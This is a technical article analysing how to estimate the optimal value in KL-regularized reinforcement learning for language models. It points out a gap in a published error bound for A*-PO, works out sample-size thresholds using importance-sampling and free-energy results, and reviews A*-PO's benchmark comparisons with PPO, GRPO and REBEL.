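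Brantley and colleagues justify assuming a positive minimum pass rate by noting that, if the minimum is 0.05, 50 answers include a correct one with probability above 90%. For a prompt at that minimum, the exact probability is 92.3% with 50 answers and 34% with the eight used in their experiments. If 7,500 prompts all had this pass rate, about 580 would still have no correct answer after 50 attempts each.

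### A published error bound and the gap in its proof

Brantley and colleagues give a bound that is meant to cover all prompts and every β at once. Let v_ref be a positive number that no prompt's pass rate falls below, and let |X| be the number of prompts. Their Lemma 5 says that, with probability at least 1 − δ/2, every prompt x satisfies

(V̂(x) − V*(x))² ≲ (β · min{exp(1/β) − 1, 1/v_ref})² · log(|X|/δ)/N.

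The sign ≲ means "at most a fixed numerical constant times". The minimum matters because exp(1/β) is astronomically large at small β, and 1/v_ref is then supposed to take its place. The proof has four steps:

1. For 0/1 rewards, V̂ = f(p̂) and V* = f(p), by the closed form.
2. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of N bounded quantities strays from its mean. Together with the union bound, it shows that |p̂ − p| is at most √(log(4|X|/δ)/(2N)) for all prompts simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − δ/2.
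3. By the mean value theorem, f(p̂) − f(p) = f′(ξ) · (p̂ − p) for some ξ between p̂ and p. The slope is f′(ξ) = β · (exp(1/β) − 1)/(1 + ξ · (exp(1/β) − 1)).
4. The slope is at most β · min{exp(1/β) − 1, 1/v_ref}. Inserting the bound on |p̂ − p| and squaring gives the lemma.

Step 4 gives two upper bounds on the slope, but only the first is justified. The denominator of the slope is at least 1, so the slope is at most β · (exp(1/β) − 1). The denominator is also larger than ξ · (exp(1/β) − 1), so the slope is smaller than β/ξ. Replacing β/ξ with β/v_ref requires ξ to be at least v_ref. The assumption guarantees that p is at least v_ref, but ξ lies between p and p̂, and p̂ can be smaller than v_ref, as it is when all sampled answers are wrong and p̂ is 0.

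Suppose that for the prompt with p = 0.1, v_ref is also 0.1, N = 8 and β = 0.001. In the 43% of samples of eight answers that contain no correct answer, |p̂ − p| is 0.1. Step 4 would limit the error to 0.001 × 10 × 0.1 = 0.001, but the actual error is 0.998. For the slope at ξ times |p̂ − p| to equal this error, ξ must be about 0.0001, a thousandth of v_ref.

Like its proof, the lemma itself fails. For this single prompt with δ = 0.1, the right-hand side goes to zero as β goes to zero, whatever the hidden constant. The left-hand side stays near 1 with probability 43%, but the lemma allows exceptions with probability at most 5%.

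An extra condition on N fixes this. By a standard Chernoff bound, p̂ falls below p/2 with probability at most exp(−pN/8). If N is at least 8 · log(4|X|/δ)/v_ref, then with probability at least 1 − δ/4 every prompt's p̂ is at least half its pass rate. Every ξ is then at least v_ref/2, so the slope is at most 2β/v_ref and the lemma holds with a larger constant. For 7,500 prompts, v_ref = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the condition requires about 1,000 answers per prompt. The factor of 8 is larger than necessary, but some condition of the form N ≥ constant · log(|X|/δ)/v_ref is unavoidable at small β, because the sample has to contain a correct answer to every prompt.

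The gap matters little at β = 0.5, the value Brantley and colleagues use for their estimates. At that value, exp(1/β) − 1 is 6.4 and 1/v_ref is at least 1, so the valid half of step 4 proves the lemma with a constant at most 6.4 times larger before squaring. The guarantee is still weak. With the constants written out, for 7,500 prompts and δ = 0.1, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 takes about 6,400 answers per prompt.

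Their main theorem uses the lemma to bound how much reward the trained policy loses relative to the tilted policy. One term of the bound is the fourth root of min{exp(1/β) − 1, 1/v_ref}² · log(|X|/δ)/N, multiplied by a measure of the policy class's complexity. If N is too small for the repaired lemma, this term is of order 1 or more, unless the complexity measure is far below 1. The theorem then holds trivially, because no policy can lose more than 1 when rewards are 0 or 1. Their qualitative conclusion, that the number of samples needed grows only polynomially in 1/v_ref, therefore still holds.

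As of January 2026, Brantley and colleagues had posted only one version of the preprint, dated 27 May 2025, and it contains the proof above. The version they published at the NeurIPS 2025 conference may differ.

### Dropping prompts with no correct sample

Prompts without a correct sample cause most of the bias at small β. Brantley and colleagues offer the option of leaving these prompts out, reasoning that training is unlikely to solve problems that the reference model cannot. But eight wrong answers are weak evidence that the reference model cannot solve a problem, since with a pass rate of 0.31 it would still get all eight wrong about 5% of the time.

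The filter also changes the estimates for the prompts that remain. V̂ is 0 for every dropped prompt, so the average over kept prompts with the same pass rate is

E[V̂ | at least one correct] = E[V̂] / (1 − (1 − p)^N).

For p = 0.1 and N = 8, the filter keeps 57% of prompts, which raises the average estimate by a factor of 1.76.

| β | V* | Average V̂, all prompts | Average V̂, kept prompts | Average error on kept prompts |
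|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.247 | 0.207 | 0.364 | +0.117 |
| 0.1 | 0.770 | 0.466 | 0.818 | +0.048 |
| 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.568 | 0.998 | +0.0005 |

In each row, V̂ is too low on average before filtering and too high afterwards. Filtering reduces the average error from −0.429 to less than 0.001 at β = 0.001, but nearly triples its size at β = 0.5, from −0.040 to +0.117.

If a prompt is so hard that its pass rate p is below 1/N, V̂ is too high every time the prompt is kept, not just on average. A kept prompt has at least one correct answer, so p̂ is at least 1/N and therefore exceeds p. Since f is increasing, V̂ then exceeds V* at any β. With eight answers, this applies to every pass rate below 0.125. A prompt with p = 0.01 passes the filter 7.7% of the time, and at β = 0.5 its estimate is then at least 0.294, more than nine times its optimal value of 0.031.

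The filter rarely drops easier prompts, so it has little effect on them. With N = 8 and β = 0.5, the ordinary Jensen bias and the effect of filtering cancel at a pass rate slightly below 0.3. Above that rate, V̂ is still too low on average after filtering. A filtered training set can therefore contain hard prompts with estimates that are too high and easier prompts with estimates that are too low.

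*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a closely related effect in GRPO. GRPO samples a group of G answers from the current policy and subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. When all answers in a group are correct or all are wrong, every difference is zero and the group contributes nothing to training, so Yang and colleagues consider only groups with mixed results. p̂ is an unbiased estimate of the current policy's pass rate over all groups, but over mixed groups it is too high on average when the pass rate is below one half and too low when it is above. For pass rates below 1/G, it is too high in every mixed group, by the same argument as for V̂.

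GRPO loses all-correct groups as well as all-wrong ones, and losing the all-correct groups pulls the average p̂ down for easy prompts. Optimal-advantage regression drops only the all-wrong prompts, so its filter raises the average p̂ at every pass rate strictly between 0 and 1. Yang and colleagues also show that for any rewards between 0 and 1, not just 0/1 rewards, keeping only groups whose rewards differ by more than some threshold biases the group average whenever the selection changes its expected value.

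The upward error comes from using the same answers both to select a prompt and to estimate its value. Estimating each kept prompt's value from N new reference answers would remove the effect of selection. At p = 0.1 and β = 0.5, the average estimate would return to 0.207. At β = 0.001, it would return to 0.568, because 43% of the new sets of N answers would again contain no correct answer.

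## How many samples continuous reward scores need

With right-or-wrong rewards and a small β, a single correct answer in the sample is enough for a good estimate. Reward-model scores vary continuously, and a larger sample usually contains a slightly better answer, so no single answer shows that the sample is large enough. Let σ be the standard deviation of the rewards for the reference model's answers to one prompt. Because β and the rewards have the same units, the number of answers needed depends on the ratio σ/β and on the shape of the reward distribution, especially its upper tail.

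### Normally distributed rewards

If the rewards follow a normal distribution with mean μ, everything has a closed form. The average of exp(r/β) is exp(μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), so

V* = μ + σ²/(2β).

Weighting a normal distribution by exp(r/β) moves it up by σ²/β and leaves its width alone. The tilted policy therefore earns σ²/β more than the reference on average. It gives half of that gain back as KL penalty, which means that

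KL(π*‖π_ref) = σ²/(2β²), while CV² = exp(σ²/β²) − 1.

The table takes μ = 0 and σ = 1.

| σ/β | V* | Mean reward under π* | KL(π*‖π_ref) | exp(KL) | CV² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7.4 | 54 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 270,000 | 7.2 × 10^10 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 5.2 × 10^21 | 2.7 × 10^43 |

The last two columns give competing estimates of how many samples Ẑ needs. They agree roughly in the first row and differ by 22 orders of magnitude in the last. At σ/β = 10, a typical answer from the tilted policy scores ten standard deviations above the reference mean, and an answer from the reference model reaches that score about once in 10^23 attempts. Nobody can check that a real reward distribution is still normal that far out, so the bottom rows show how the difficulty grows but are not predictions about any actual model.

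### Where the figure of 10^40 samples comes from

Matrenok and colleagues use the last row to argue that estimating Z directly is hopeless. Their signal-to-noise ratio is the mean of Ẑ divided by its standard deviation, which for normal rewards is

√N / √(exp(σ²/β²) − 1).

With σ = 1 and β = 0.1, this ratio reaches 1 at N = exp(100). The paper rounds exp(100) to 10^40, although it is about 2.7 × 10^43. The paper also uses the large-sample formula β · CV/√N for the standard deviation of V̂, and this formula requires N to be much larger than exp(σ²/β²) here.

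Matrenok and colleagues compare noise levels at 10 answers per prompt, where the condition fails for any β below about 0.66σ. For N = 10, σ = 1 and β = 0.1, the formula gives a standard deviation of 1.6 × 10^20, but the standard deviation of V̂ is at most σ for every N and every β. This limit follows from the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, a standard bound on the variance of smooth functions of normal variables. It applies because raising one sampled reward slightly raises V̂ by that amount times the answer's share of the total weight, and the squares of these shares add up to at most 1.

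With a small sample and a small β, V̂ is therefore fairly steady but much too low. The figure of 10^40 is the sample size needed to keep the variance of Ẑ small, which is a stricter requirement than an accurate V̂.

### The threshold set by the KL divergence

Fewer samples suffice. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) studies the general problem of learning about one distribution from samples of another. The ratio π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), written ρ(y), equals w/Z, and L denotes KL(π*‖π_ref). Ẑ/Z is then the average of ρ over the N reference answers, and we need to know how large N must be for this average to be close to 1. Their theorem has two parts, in which Y is an answer drawn from the tilted policy.

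If N = exp(L + t) with t ≥ 0, then

E|Ẑ/Z − 1| ≤ exp(−t/4) + 2√P(log ρ(Y) > L + t/2).

If N = exp(L − t), then for any δ between 0 and 1,

P(Ẑ/Z ≥ 1 − δ) ≤ exp(−t/2) + P(log ρ(Y) ≤ L − t/2)/(1 − δ).

Above exp(L) the estimate becomes good, and below exp(L) it probably falls short. The lower half takes only two applications of Markov's inequality:

1. Set a cutoff c = exp(L − t/2). Since ρ averages 1 over reference answers, one such answer exceeds the cutoff with probability at most 1/c. At least one of N does so with probability at most N/c = exp(−t/2).
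2. If none does, Ẑ/Z is an average of ratios below the cutoff. The mean of that average is the probability that the tilted policy gives to answers below the cutoff, P(ρ(Y) ≤ c). So the average reaches 1 − δ with probability at most P(ρ(Y) ≤ c)/(1 − δ).

For the upper half, the cutoff is c = exp(L + t/2). The contribution of answers below c to the sample average has variance at most c/N = exp(−t/2), and the square root of this bound gives the term exp(−t/4). Answers above c may be missing from the sample, but they contribute little to Z if the tilted policy rarely produces them.

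Both halves are informative only if log ρ(Y) stays near its mean L. This is the condition that matters in practice. By the definitions of ρ and V*,

log ρ(Y) = (r(Y) − V*)/β,

so its standard deviation, s, is the spread of rewards under the tilted policy divided by β. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a version for partition functions in which s sets the width of the transition directly. With N = exp(L + ks) for some k > 0, the expected relative error is at most exp(−ks/4) + 4/k. That version requires the average of exp(|r|/β) to stay finite when β is slightly smaller, and bounded and normal rewards both meet this requirement.

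For normal rewards, s = σ/β. At σ/β = 10, the transition is centered at N = exp(50), and the window within one s of the center in log N runs from about N = 2 × 10^17 to 10^26. The two bounds don't determine what happens inside such a window, but *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) gives a single necessary and sufficient condition that does.

### Why the variance asks for too much

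The variance of Ẑ depends on the average of w², which depends more heavily on rare, high-reward answers than the average of w does. For normal rewards, the average of w comes mostly from answers with rewards near μ + σ²/β, and the average of w² from answers with rewards near μ + 2σ²/β. At σ/β = 10, these rewards are 10 and 20 standard deviations above the mean. Answers with rewards more than 15 standard deviations above the mean contribute less than a millionth of Z, so a sample can contain none of them and still give an excellent estimate of Z.

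The variance criterion never requires fewer samples than the KL criterion, because 1 + CV² is the average of ρ(Y), which is at least exp(L) by Jensen's inequality. The two nearly agree when ρ is nearly constant over the answers the tilted policy produces. This happens with right-or-wrong rewards at small β, where both criteria give roughly 1/p. For normal rewards, however, log(1 + CV²) is exactly 2L.

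Suppose, in an example adapted from Chatterjee and Diaconis, that a grader awards one point for each of 100 independent checks and that a reference answer passes each with probability 0.5. With β = 1.18, the tilted policy passes each with probability 0.7. Then exp(L) is about 3,700, while 1 + CV² is about 2.8 million. The value of exp(L) is only a rough figure, because s is 3.9 here and exp(3.9) is about 50, but even 50 times 3,700 is 185,000, well below 2.8 million.

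The difference can be infinite. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) notes that the mean squared error may be infinite while the average absolute error stays moderate. For example, if rewards have an exponential tail, with probability exp(−λt) of exceeding t, and λβ = 1.5, then CV² is infinite but KL(π*‖π_ref) is 0.90.

### Below the threshold, the largest reward decides

Samples of practical size are often nowhere near exp(L), so it is useful to know what V̂ estimates there. A short calculation shows it for normal rewards:

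1. Among N rewards, the expected number near μ + zσ is proportional to N · exp(−z²/2), ignoring slowly varying factors. It drops to about 1 at z = √(2 ln N), so this is roughly where the largest sampled reward lies.
2. Each reward at that level has weight exp((μ + zσ)/β). The total weight at level z is therefore proportional to exp(−z²/2 + zσ/β), which rises until z = σ/β.
3. If √(2 ln N) is below σ/β, the total is still rising where the sample ends, so the few largest rewards supply most of Ẑ.
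4. Keeping only the largest, Ẑ is about (1/N) · exp((μ + σ√(2 ln N))/β).

Taking the logarithm and multiplying by β gives

V̂ ≈ μ + σ√(2 ln N) − β ln N.

The formula equals V* when √(2 ln N) = σ/β, or N = exp(σ²/(2β²)) = exp(L). *Free-energy estimates from nonequilibrium trajectories under varying-temperature protocols* (2023) derives the same threshold from the probability of the dominant value, which is of order exp(−L), so seeing that value takes about exp(L) trials.

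With μ = 0, σ = 1, β = 0.1 and N = 1,000, the square root is 3.72 and the correction β ln N is 0.69, so V̂ is about 3.0, while V* is 5.0. Even 3.0 is too high, because the largest of 1,000 standard normal values averages 3.24, not 3.72. *Improving free-energy estimates from unidirectional work measurements* (Palassini and Ritort, 2011) derives corrections for finite N that lower the average V̂ to about 2.6. The next table compares the simple formula with a more careful estimate for several sample sizes.

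| N | Simple formula | Average V̂, approximately | V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 5.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 5.0 |

Increasing the sample from a thousand answers to a million removes less than half of the remaining error. Repeating the experiment would not reveal this error, because V̂ at N = 1,000 has a standard deviation of roughly 0.35 and the true value lies about seven standard deviations above the average estimate.

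A warning sign is visible in the weights themselves in this case, because the top answer has about twice the weight of the other 999 combined. Chatterjee and Diaconis propose the average share of the largest weight as a test of convergence, with a threshold such as 0.01, and prove that this share must be small whenever the estimate is good. Eight answers can never pass at that threshold, since the largest of eight shares is at least one eighth. Chatterjee and Diaconis also show that a small share doesn't guarantee a good estimate. In their counterexample, a single rare outcome holds about half the probability of the target distribution, and the test looks perfect until that outcome is sampled. The estimated CV² looks perfect in the same way on a hard prompt when every sampled answer is wrong.

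They are more critical of the common practice of testing for convergence with a variance estimated from the sample. For any tolerance ε, they prove that this variance estimate falls below ε with probability at least 1 − 4ε at some sample size that depends only on ε. Because that size doesn't depend on how far apart the two distributions are, the test will sometimes be passed long before the estimate it is meant to check has converged.

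### The random energy model

The change of behavior at exp(L) is a known phase transition. In the random energy model, which Derrida introduced in 1981 as a simplified model of a disordered magnet, each of a huge number of states has an independent random energy. The partition function adds up exp(−energy/temperature) over the states. At high temperature very many states contribute, and below a critical temperature the system freezes into a handful of states with the lowest energies. To get V̂, let the N sampled rewards play the part of the energies with the sign reversed, and let β be the temperature. For normal rewards, the critical value is

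β_c = σ/√(2 ln N),

which is 0.49σ for 8 answers, 0.27σ for 1,000 and 0.19σ for a million. Suárez and colleagues give the bias below β_c as a fraction of its one-sample value, (1 − √(ln N/L))², in the limit where N and σ/β are both large. With L = 50 and N = 1,000, the fraction is 39%. Their simulations show a more gradual transition when σ/β is small.

They also describe a second threshold, at N = exp(σ²/β²). Between the two, V̂ is nearly unbiased in this limit, but its random errors still depend on the few largest rewards and do not follow a bell curve. The central limit theorem applies only above the second threshold. Matrenok and colleagues calculated this second sample size, which ordinary error bars require, but V̂ is close to V* with far fewer samples. For normal rewards, Palassini and Ritort find a remaining bias of β ln 2 at the first threshold, which is 0.07 when β = 0.1. Reaching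 the first threshold would still take 5 × 10^21 answers in that example, so Matrenok and colleagues' conclusion that nobody can estimate Z this way stands.

### What physicists learned from the same average

Physicists had already found the same threshold when estimating free energies from work measurements, with kT in place of β. Jarzynski estimated the number of runs needed from the probability that a run is among those that dominate the average. His estimate is the exponential of a relative entropy, the same exp(L) that Chatterjee and Diaconis derived nine years later with a more careful argument. In one of his examples, a piston moves very quickly into a gas of n particles. The dominant runs are those in which all the particles start in the far half of the container, so about 2^n runs are needed to see one. *How many trials should you expect to perform* (Yunger Halpern and Jarzynski,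 2016) refined the estimate by letting the experimenter choose how dominant a run has to be.

Jarzynski also noticed that the direction of the divergence matters. KL(π*‖π_ref) determines the number of samples needed, whereas the one-sample bias is β times KL(π_ref‖π*). The two divergences are equal for normal rewards but not in general. On the earlier prompt with a pass rate of one in a thousand and β = 0.1, exp(KL(π*‖π_ref)) is about 620 and exp(KL(π_ref‖π*)) is 23, so inferring the sample size from the one-sample bias would give far too few samples.

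Jarzynski cites Gore, Ritort and Bustamante as finding that the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the average work lost as heat, which corresponds to βL when rewards are normal. Experiments support this. Palassini and Ritort used a laser trap to pull DNA hairpins apart and let them close again, and measuring both directions gave them a reliable value to compare their estimates with. For one hairpin with average losses of about 14 kT, the estimate from refolding was off by 6.6 ± 2.0 kT with 36 cycles and by 5.1 ± 0.6 kT with 289, both far below the threshold of about a million cycles that those losses imply.

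Kuang, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Gamma estimator of Jarzynski equality for recovering binding energies*, report from simulations that thousands of measurements are too few once the work fluctuates by more than 4 kT. The normal formula gives the same limit, since exp(4²/2) is about 3,000. Aspas-Caceres, Rico-Pasto and colleagues (2022), in *Folding Free Energy Determination of an RNA Three-Way Junction Using Fluctuation Theorems*, describe the same constraint for an RNA molecule with long-tailed work distributions.

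*Systematic Finite-Sampling Inaccuracy in Free Energy Differences and Other Nonlinear Quantities* stresses that this error does not come from poor experimental technique and remains even when every sample is a perfect draw from the right distribution. A plot of the running estimate can still reveal it. In *Fluctuation theorems with optical tweezers* (2025), the running exponential average jumps suddenly when rare events arrive. V̂ does the same below the threshold. It falls slowly, by at most β ln 2 for each doubling of N, while no new record reward appears, and jumps up when one does.

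### Rewards with a limited range

Many reward functions have a floor and a ceiling, which rules out the extreme rows of the first table. If the rewards to a prompt lie in an interval of length R, every weight lies between some m and M = m · exp(R/β). The largest possible CV² follows in three steps:

1. For any weight w in this range, (M − w)(w − m) ≥ 0. Averaging over reference answers and rearranging gives Var_ref(w) ≤ (M − Z)(Z − m).
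2. Dividing by Z² gives CV² ≤ (M/Z − 1)(1 − m/Z).
3. The right-hand side is largest at Z = 2mM/(m + M), where it equals (M − m)²/(4mM).

Substituting M/m = exp(R/β) gives

CV² ≤ sinh²(R/(2β)), where sinh(u) = (exp(u) − exp(−u))/2.

The bound is 1.4 at R/β = 2, 37 at R/β = 5 and about 5,500 at R/β = 10. At R/β = 100 it is 6.7 × 10^42, so a ceiling alone helps little when β is very small.

The worst case is a prompt with only two rewards, at the ends of the range, where the higher one has probability 1/(1 + exp(R/β)). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, about one answer in 22,000 has the higher reward, but the tilted policy produces such answers half the time. The KL rule fails on this prompt. L is 4.3, so exp(L) is only 74, but it takes thousands of answers to find one with the higher reward. The condition on log ρ(Y) does not hold, because log ρ(Y) is either 9.3 or −0.7, with equal probability, and neither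 value is close to 4.3.

Missing the rare answers halves Ẑ, which lowers V̂ by only β ln 2, or 0.07. The largest possible one-sample bias for any distribution on this range is 0.67, and it occurs at a pass rate of about 0.1, where CV² is below 9. A large relative variance therefore identifies prompts where Ẑ is unreliable, but not necessarily those where V̂ has the largest error.

The shape of the reward distribution can matter as much as its spread. Rewards distributed uniformly between 0 and 1 have σ = 0.29, so at β = 0.1 the ratio σ/β is 2.9. A normal distribution with that ratio has a CV² of about 4,200, but the uniform distribution has a CV² of 4 because its best rewards are not rare. Matrenok and colleagues use this by replacing each reward with its quantile among reference answers, which makes the distribution uniform, so Z is known exactly.

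### Which ratios occur in practice

For right-or-wrong rewards, σ is at most 0.5, so σ/β is at most 1 at the β of 0.5 that Brantley and colleagues use for estimation. At their training value, β = 0.001, σ/β could be as high as 500.

There is less evidence for reward models. Matrenok and colleagues give 0.1 or lower as the typical β. With their σ of 1, which they assume for illustration and did not measure, σ/β is 10 or more. They also report that the rewards in their own experiments have a right tail, which would require more samples than a normal distribution does. Reward models have no common scale, so σ/β can't be inferred from β alone. Even if a developer rescales the scores to have standard deviation 1 over a whole dataset, the typical σ within one prompt is smaller, because part of the variation is between prompts.

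Anyone with a batch of scored answers can measure the ratio σ/β for their own prompts. Unlike CV², σ depends mostly on ordinary answers, and for normal rewards 32 answers are enough to estimate it to within about 13%. Comparing σ/β with the critical ratio √(2 ln N) then shows which regime applies. The critical ratio is 2.0 for 8 answers, 2.6 for 32 and 3.7 for 1,000. At β = 0.1, these are σ values of 0.20, 0.26 and 0.37. A long right tail would make even smaller spreads risky, while a ceiling on the rewards would allow larger ones.

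The KL divergence of an already trained policy from the reference also gives a rough estimate of how many samples are needed. If a policy trained with the same reward and β is close to the optimum, and its divergence on a typical prompt is 10, then estimating V* for that prompt takes on the order of exp(10), or about 22,000, reference answers. By the same estimate, eight answers would be enough for a divergence of about 2. Sampling from a policy q that is closer to π* would reduce the number, provided that each weight is multiplied by π_ref/q.

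## Training a policy by regressing on the optimal advantage

Brantley and colleagues use V̂ to turn reinforcement learning into a regression problem. Taking the logarithm of the formula for the tilted policy and multiplying by β gives

β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = r(x,y) − V*(x).

The right-hand side is the optimal advantage A*(x,y), the amount by which an answer's reward exceeds the optimal value of its prompt. A developer can estimate it from the reward and the reference model alone. The left-hand side describes the policy that training is meant to produce. The method, A*-PO, adjusts the policy to reduce the difference between the two sides.

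### The loss and its minimum

For an answer y to a prompt x, the loss is

(β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − (r(x,y) − V̂(x)))².

If V̂ equals V*, the tilted policy is the only policy that makes this loss zero for every answer. The loss on an answer is zero exactly when π(y|x) equals π_ref(y|x) · exp((r(x,y) − V*(x))/β), which is the probability the tilted policy assigns to that answer.

In the earlier example with two equally likely answers and β = 1, the optimal value is 0.620, so the optimal advantage is 0.380 for the right answer and −0.620 for the wrong one. The tilted policy raises the right answer's probability from 0.5 to 0.731 and lowers the wrong one's from 0.5 to 0.269. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are 0.380 and −0.620, which equal the advantages, so both losses are zero.

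The identity holds for each answer separately, so the tilted policy has zero loss whatever distribution the training answers come from. The same loss can therefore be used for both on-policy and off-policy training, although it doesn't directly constrain the policy on answers that never appear in the training data.

With V̂ known, each update also needs only one answer per prompt. REBEL, an earlier regression method by some of the same researchers, fits the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt. The optimal value cancels out, so REBEL doesn't have to estimate it, but every update has to process both answers.

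### How A*-PO runs

The procedure has one step before training and three that repeat during it:

1. Sample N answers to every training prompt from the reference policy, score them, and store one number, V̂(x), for each prompt. Prompts with no correct answer can be dropped here.
2. Take a batch of prompts and sample one answer to each from the current policy.
3. Score each answer and subtract the stored V̂ to get its estimated advantage.
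4. Take a few gradient steps on the squared loss, then return to step 2 with the updated policy.

A gradient step makes an answer more likely if its scaled log-ratio is below its estimated advantage and less likely if it is above. A*-PO is simpler than the two most common alternatives, PPO (proximal policy optimization) and GRPO. It needs neither PPO's critic, which is a second network, nor GRPO's groups of answers during training. It also doesn't clip its updates, which both alternatives do to remove the incentive to change an answer's probability too much at once.

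The regression target also stays fixed throughout training. Brantley and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the method approaches the tilted policy's reward without special exploration.

### Two KL coefficients

The experiments depart from the derivation by using two coefficients, β₁ = 1/2 for V̂ and β₂ = 0.001 for the loss. The small β₂ lets the policy move far from the reference. Brantley and colleagues use these values for every model and dataset.

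β₁ determines how the training signal divides between correct and incorrect answers. The table shows this for a prompt where four of eight reference answers are correct.

| β₁ | V̂ | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.9993 | +0.0007 | −0.9993 |
| 0.5 | 0.717 | +0.283 | −0.717 |
| 1 | 0.620 | +0.380 | −0.620 |
| ∞ | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

If β₁ and β₂ were both 0.001, training on this prompt would do almost nothing except make wrong answers less likely. With β₁ = 1/2, correct answers also get a substantial positive advantage. But when β₁ and β₂ differ, an accurate V̂ no longer leads to a zero loss. On any prompt whose answers earn different rewards, the optimal value is higher at β₂ = 0.001 than at β₁ = 1/2, so no policy can fit every answer exactly.

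### Results on short mathematics problems

Brantley and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters separately on the MATH and GSM8K datasets. GSM8K contains about 7,500 grade-school word problems for training. Answers could be up to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) long. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Every method made 25 passes through the data on four H100 GPUs, and the times for A*-PO include the sampling before training.

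On GSM8K, all four methods reached similar accuracy. A*-PO took about half as long as GRPO and PPO, used the least memory and ended closest to the reference model. REBEL was about as fast as A*-PO but needed much more memory. The next table gives the results after training on MATH. Memory is the peak share of GPU memory used, and MATH500 is a standard test of 500 problems.

| Model size | Method | Hours | Memory (%) | KL from reference | MATH500 (%) |
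|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | PPO | 10.8 | 42.6 | 0.151 | 57.0 |
| 1.5B | GRPO | 15.0 | 42.2 | 0.091 | 58.0 |
| 1.5B | REBEL | 10.3 | 63.3 | 0.098 | 57.8 |
| 1.5B | A*-PO | 6.9 | 41.6 | 0.069 | 57.8 |
| 3B | PPO | 13.6 | 55.0 | 0.111 | 65.8 |
| 3B | GRPO | 18.3 | 49.8 | 0.102 | 66.0 |
| 3B | REBEL | 12.9 | 74.3 | 0.099 | 67.0 |
| 3B | A*-PO | 8.8 | 49.3 | 0.082 | 66.2 |
| 7B | PPO | 20.5 | 92.8 | 0.133 | 74.4 |
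| 7B | GRPO | 20.2 | 77.8 | 0.172 | 73.2 |
| 7B | REBEL | 14.7 | 98.8 | 0.124 | 74.6 |
| 7B | A*-PO | 11.0 | 76.6 | 0.078 | 76.2 |

GRPO took 1.8 to 2.2 times as long as A*-PO, PPO 1.5 to 1.9 times, and REBEL 1.3 to 1.5 times. Much of the gap between GRPO and A*-PO comes from the number of answers they sample. Over 25 passes, A*-PO samples 187,500 answers from the current policy and 60,000 from the reference, while GRPO with two answers per prompt samples 375,000 and computes gradients on all of them.

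The paper's summary reports that A*-PO reduces memory use by over 30%, but on MATH this holds only against REBEL at the two smaller model sizes. GRPO's peak memory was at most 1.3 percentage points higher than A*-PO's.

The differences in accuracy are small. On MATH500, 0.2 percentage points is one problem, and a score near 75% has a sampling error of about two points. The gap between A*-PO and the best other method is one problem at 1.5B, four at 3B and eight at 7B, where A*-PO leads. Its largest lead over any method is 15 problems, over GRPO at 7B. Brantley and colleagues report one score per method, without repeated training runs. All four methods improved on the base models, which scored 45.8%, 50.8% and 62.8%, by far more than they differ from each other.

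The MATH-trained models were also tested on three other problem sets: Minerva Math, OlympiadBench and the AMC 2023 competition. Across the nine combinations of model size and test, A*-PO tied for first once, came second seven times and came third once. REBEL was first or tied for first in six. These results show no sign that storing a value for each training prompt harms performance on new problems, but they also don't show that A*-PO is more accurate.

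Two baseline settings make the comparison less clear-cut. GRPO used groups of only two answers. At any pass rate, both answers earn the same reward at least half the time, which gives GRPO no learning signal. Larger groups would waste fewer prompts but take longer. PPO and GRPO had a KL penalty of only 0.0001, a tenth of A*-PO's β₂, and REBEL had none, so A*-PO's lower KL may come partly from its stronger penalty.

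### Longer answers

The next experiment used answers of up to 16,384 tokens, closer to what current reasoning models produce. The starting model was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its R1 reasoning model. Brantley and colleagues trained it on 5,000 problems with eight GPUs and the same settings as before, but REBEL ran out of memory.

They tested the models on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME and of HMMT's February contest, sampling 32 answers to each problem. The table gives the average accuracy of single answers and the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the 32.

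| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Pass@32 (%) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 15.21 | 42.50 | – |
| PPO | 21.52 | 55.00 | 88 |
| GRPO | 20.97 | 49.17 | 90 |
| A*-PO | 21.57 | 50.83 | 49 |

A*-PO has the highest average accuracy, but it leads PPO by only 0.05 points, and each is ahead on two of the four competitions. PPO's Pass@32 is about four points higher, or five problems out of 120. The clearest difference is again in time, with A*-PO needing a little over half as many hours as the others.

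### How many reference answers are needed

Brantley and colleagues varied N from 1 to 32 for the 3B model on MATH. As N grew, the regression loss fell steadily and the training reward almost always rose. Accuracy on MATH500 also rose, but levelled off at about N = 8.

Brantley and colleagues offer an explanation for the plateau. After training, the policy's accuracy with a single answer falls between the reference model's Pass@4 and Pass@8, the rates at which at least one of four or eight sampled answers is correct. They hypothesize that V̂ should at least approximate Pass@4 performance, and that eight samples are enough for this.

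The evidence for this explanation is limited. The paper compares trained accuracy with Pass@K for all three model sizes and both datasets, but varies N for only one model on one dataset. A more direct test would be to find models whose trained accuracy matches Pass@K at a different K, and check whether the plateau moves with K. Also, with β₁ = 1/2, V̂ is often far below Pass@N. On the earlier prompt with a pass rate of 0.1, V̂ averages 0.207, while Pass@8 is 0.57.

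V̂ keeps improving across the plateau. On that same prompt, its standard deviation falls from 0.197 at N = 8 to about 0.10 at N = 32, and the Jensen bias falls from 0.040 to about 0.01. Errors of this size may not hurt training. MATH500's sampling error of about two points could also hide a small further gain.

### What happens when β₁ changes

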